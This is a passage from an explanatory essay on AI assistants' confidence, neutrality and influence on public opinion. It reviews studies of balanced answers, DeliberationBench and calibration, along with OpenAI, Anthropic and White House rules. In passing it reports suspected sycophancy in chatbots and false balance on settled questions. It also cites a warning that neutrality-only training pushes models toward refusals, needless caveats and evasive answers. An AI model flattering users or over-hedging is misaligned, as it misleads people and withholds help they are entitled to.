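| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, people approved of the balanced answers almost as much as answers that took their own side. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the balanced answer met the definition of neutrality on 60% of issues. The gap in approval was wider in some groups, though. Among opponents of legal abortion, approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for an answer on their side, and among supporters of moving police funding to social services, it was 14 points lower. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because it treated the question as having two sides.

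Approval was also lukewarm, at 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". The result for any single issue is uncertain, because only about 190 people, divided into two sides, rated each kind of answer on each issue. GPT 5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, so the study cannot show whether other models would have done as well with the same format.

This standard gives researchers a testable definition of "the right amount of hedging" on questions of value, which calibration cannot provide. On questions of fact, though, it could reward false balance. If many people wrongly believe that vaccines cause autism, an answer that gives their view a respectful paragraph may win more balanced approval than a correct one. For this reason, Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend mainly on values, such as carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. They suggest that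 the need to satisfy both sides would encourage accuracy on factual questions too, but they have not tested this.

The two kinds of question are hard to keep apart, as the minimum wage shows. After reading Gemini's usual answer on the subject, one participant wrote that they hadn't considered before that a minimum wage could hurt people. Learning that this argument existed was useful, but the participant's approval of the answer doesn't show whether it conveyed how strong the evidence for the argument was.

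### Comparing assistants with public deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an assistant by how it changes people's views. Its standard is the *deliberative poll*, in which randomly chosen citizens give their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then give their views again. The idea is that people who disagree about tax can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

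Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four such polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held between 2019 and 2023. They then asked 4,088 Americans to rate some of the proposals from 0 to 10, chat with one of six models, and rate the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel, as a control. The six were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

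About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats, both on American politics (p = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern.

The chats differed from deliberation in that they left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged, while the original polls had reduced it by 0.31 points. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, because a chatbot may challenge people less than a stranger who disagrees with them.

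The benchmark compares the direction of opinion change, so it is a poor test of overconfidence. If an assistant doubled every shift in opinion by overstating its case, the correlation with the deliberative polls would be the same. A version that also compared the size of the shifts could detect this, but researchers would then have to allow for the chats being shorter than the deliberative polls, at only ten minutes on average.

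Deliberative polls are an imperfect standard in other ways too. Somebody has to choose the briefing material, the results go out of date, and an assistant might draw on good evidence that the citizens never saw. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating each large difference and advise against training models to match the polls.

### What assistants could do differently

A company could make several changes without knowing exactly how much its assistant shifts public belief. One is to have the assistant state its confidence in each claim separately. If an answer contains five independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59%, so readers can't tell whether a single "I'm fairly sure" at the top applies to each claim or to all five together. An answer on the minimum wage might state plainly that a rise increases pay for most low-paid workers who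 keep their jobs, and add that the effect on employment is uncertain. In the experiment by Davoodi and Lombrozo, doubt about one point seemed to spread to another, and separating the claims could also prevent this. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, which tested word-by-word marking, suggests that too much detail may not help.

The assistant could also report how experts are divided, preferably with a count from a survey, because Koehler's experiments suggest that quoting one expert from each side makes a near-consensus look weaker. A count helps most on settled questions, but on open ones it also gives users a reason to expect the answer might change. However, many subjects have no recent survey, and experts who rely on the same flawed studies can make the same mistake.

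An assistant would help to keep unsettled questions open by saying what evidence would change its answer. For example, it might say that it would be much less confident that social media causes depression in teenagers if a large trial found that those who gave it up for a year did not become less depressed. A user who later hears of such a trial will know that the old answer is out of date, and may be less inclined to see a revised answer as a betrayal. Researchers could test whether the assistant would change its answer as it said by showing it an invented report of that trial and checking whether its stated confidence fell. Such a sentence is easy to add, but I know of no experiment on how it affects trust.

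A published track record would show users errors in an assistant's confidence that few could detect themselves. A user would have to check about 85 answers to notice a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 resolved claims, an evaluator could detect a gap of about 3 points and report it by subject. The record would have to come from questions with known answers, so it would be a better guide to an assistant's claims about next year's unemployment rate than to its claims about the minimum wage.

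Users would have more reason to believe such a record if someone other than the company compiled it. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that companies cannot credibly grade their own models, and that simple tests miss important faults. A model can do well on a political questionnaire, for example, while presenting false balance on settled questions. The researchers interviewed experts about how they judge AI answers, turned the experts' reasoning into written standards and built automated judges to apply them.

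The experts' agreement with one another on the neutrality of AI answers about the news was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 on a different measure, of how well it matched the experts' consensus. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such evaluators, so they have an interest in concluding that companies need evaluators.

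### Why varied wording is not enough

Assistants could also differ more from one another, so that fewer people make the same mistake. Varying their wording would be the easiest way to do this, but it would leave the errors almost unchanged. Suppose training has made an assistant 90% confident in a false claim. If half its users read "very likely" and the other half read "probably", some will be less sure than others, but all of them will have moved towards the false claim. Similarly, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging repeated answers from one model hardly reduced its error.

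Two assistants' errors become more independent only when the errors have different causes. The assistants would have to learn from different evidence, or weigh it by different methods, so that a flawed study misled one and not the other. Buying a model from another company doesn't guarantee this, because leading models share errors. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, the six models also had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated some of them as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

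Real variety also has drawbacks. A company that ignored good evidence to be different would make its users worse off, and several earlier comparisons found that the most accurate model beat a varied group. Assistants that differed in their politics might simply attract people who already agreed with them. Variety is therefore most valuable on questions where researchers can defend several readings of the evidence, and least valuable on settled ones.

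### What developers and governments require

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the latest version, dated 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is based on five values, two of which bear directly on confidence and influence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the revision drops most of the rules on style.

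In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave more detailed instructions for contested questions. It told the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions, the model should generally explain the context without taking a stance, except on violations of fundamental rights, such as slavery. Where no valid opposing view existed, it should avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". OpenAI described the goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

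These instructions leave some hard cases unresolved. Under the 2025 version, the model was supposed to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but a view can have wide public acceptance and little evidence. One of its sample answers, on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, includes the points that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and that opponents think they could discourage investment, but not how well the evidence supports either claim.

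A company can also change its assistant's hedging without changing its published principles. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the GPT-5.3 Instant model in ChatGPT reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The update might have corrected both over-hedging and under-hedging. But the entry gives no figures for how often the model hedged before and after, or on which subjects, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the answers became better calibrated.

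Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which asks for a model that is exceptionally helpful and also honest and thoughtful. It extends calibration to ethics. In a passage that rickmossart quotes in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, it asks Claude to try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". This presumably means that Claude should be no surer of a moral view than the arguments justify, since "calibrated" can't have its usual statistical meaning here. That is a reasonable aim, but outsiders can't measure it as they can statistical calibration.

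In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says the constitution commits to building an "epistemic ecosystem of trust". Shany objects that the document avoids the question of what happens if this commitment conflicts with the loyalty Anthropic expects from Claude. The same question could arise at any company whose assistant answers questions about AI regulation.

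In July 2025 the White House required US government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, as Stray and colleagues describe it. The executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also called for models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. All three sets of rules favour honesty about uncertainty, but they treat values differently. OpenAI's 2025 text asked the model to withhold a stance on most moral questions, Anthropic asks for uncertainty in proportion to the arguments, and the White House required neutrality in AI sold to the government.

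A company that tested only for neutrality could produce an assistant that hedges too much. Phan and colleagues warn that training a model only to treat both sides alike pushes it towards refusals, caveats and answers that present two sides without a conclusion. Training it only to be helpful makes it adopt whatever slant the user's request contains. They avoided both problems by rewarding balance and helpfulness together, so that an evasive answer received little reward however balanced it was. Their model's score for even treatment rose from 21% to 62%, and it became much more helpful.

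### Whether a common rule adds uniformity

If every company follows the same rule about confidence, assistants may become even more alike, and any mistake in the rule will reach all their users. If a regulator had listed the cause of ulcers as a settled question in 1980, every assistant would have had to state the acid theory without hedging. OpenAI accepts part of this concern in *Collective alignment* (2025), which compares its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide and states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

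The usual reply is that a rule about confidence need not dictate conclusions, just as accounting standards make companies report profits in the same way without making their profits equal. Two calibrated assistants can disagree about the minimum wage if they have weighed the evidence differently, and a common scale would make their disagreement easier to see. If one states 60% and the other 80%, a user who asks only one of them still learns that the question is open, which the user would not learn if both simply sounded confident.

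This reply works for rules that require companies to test calibration, publish the results or announce changes in how their assistants hedge. It is much weaker for rules that specify which questions are settled, which views deserve a paragraph or which automated judge every company must satisfy. If all companies trained their models to score well with the same judge, the models would pick up its errors, however varied they had been before.

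Stray and colleagues prefer an information source that people on every side trust to several that opposing groups trust separately, and they would accept some uniformity to get it. They still see a place for openly partisan AIs. Their argument is strongest for questions of value, where a broadly trusted assistant can explain each side's view to the other. It is weaker for open questions of fact, because an error in a source that everybody trusts may go unchallenged for longer.
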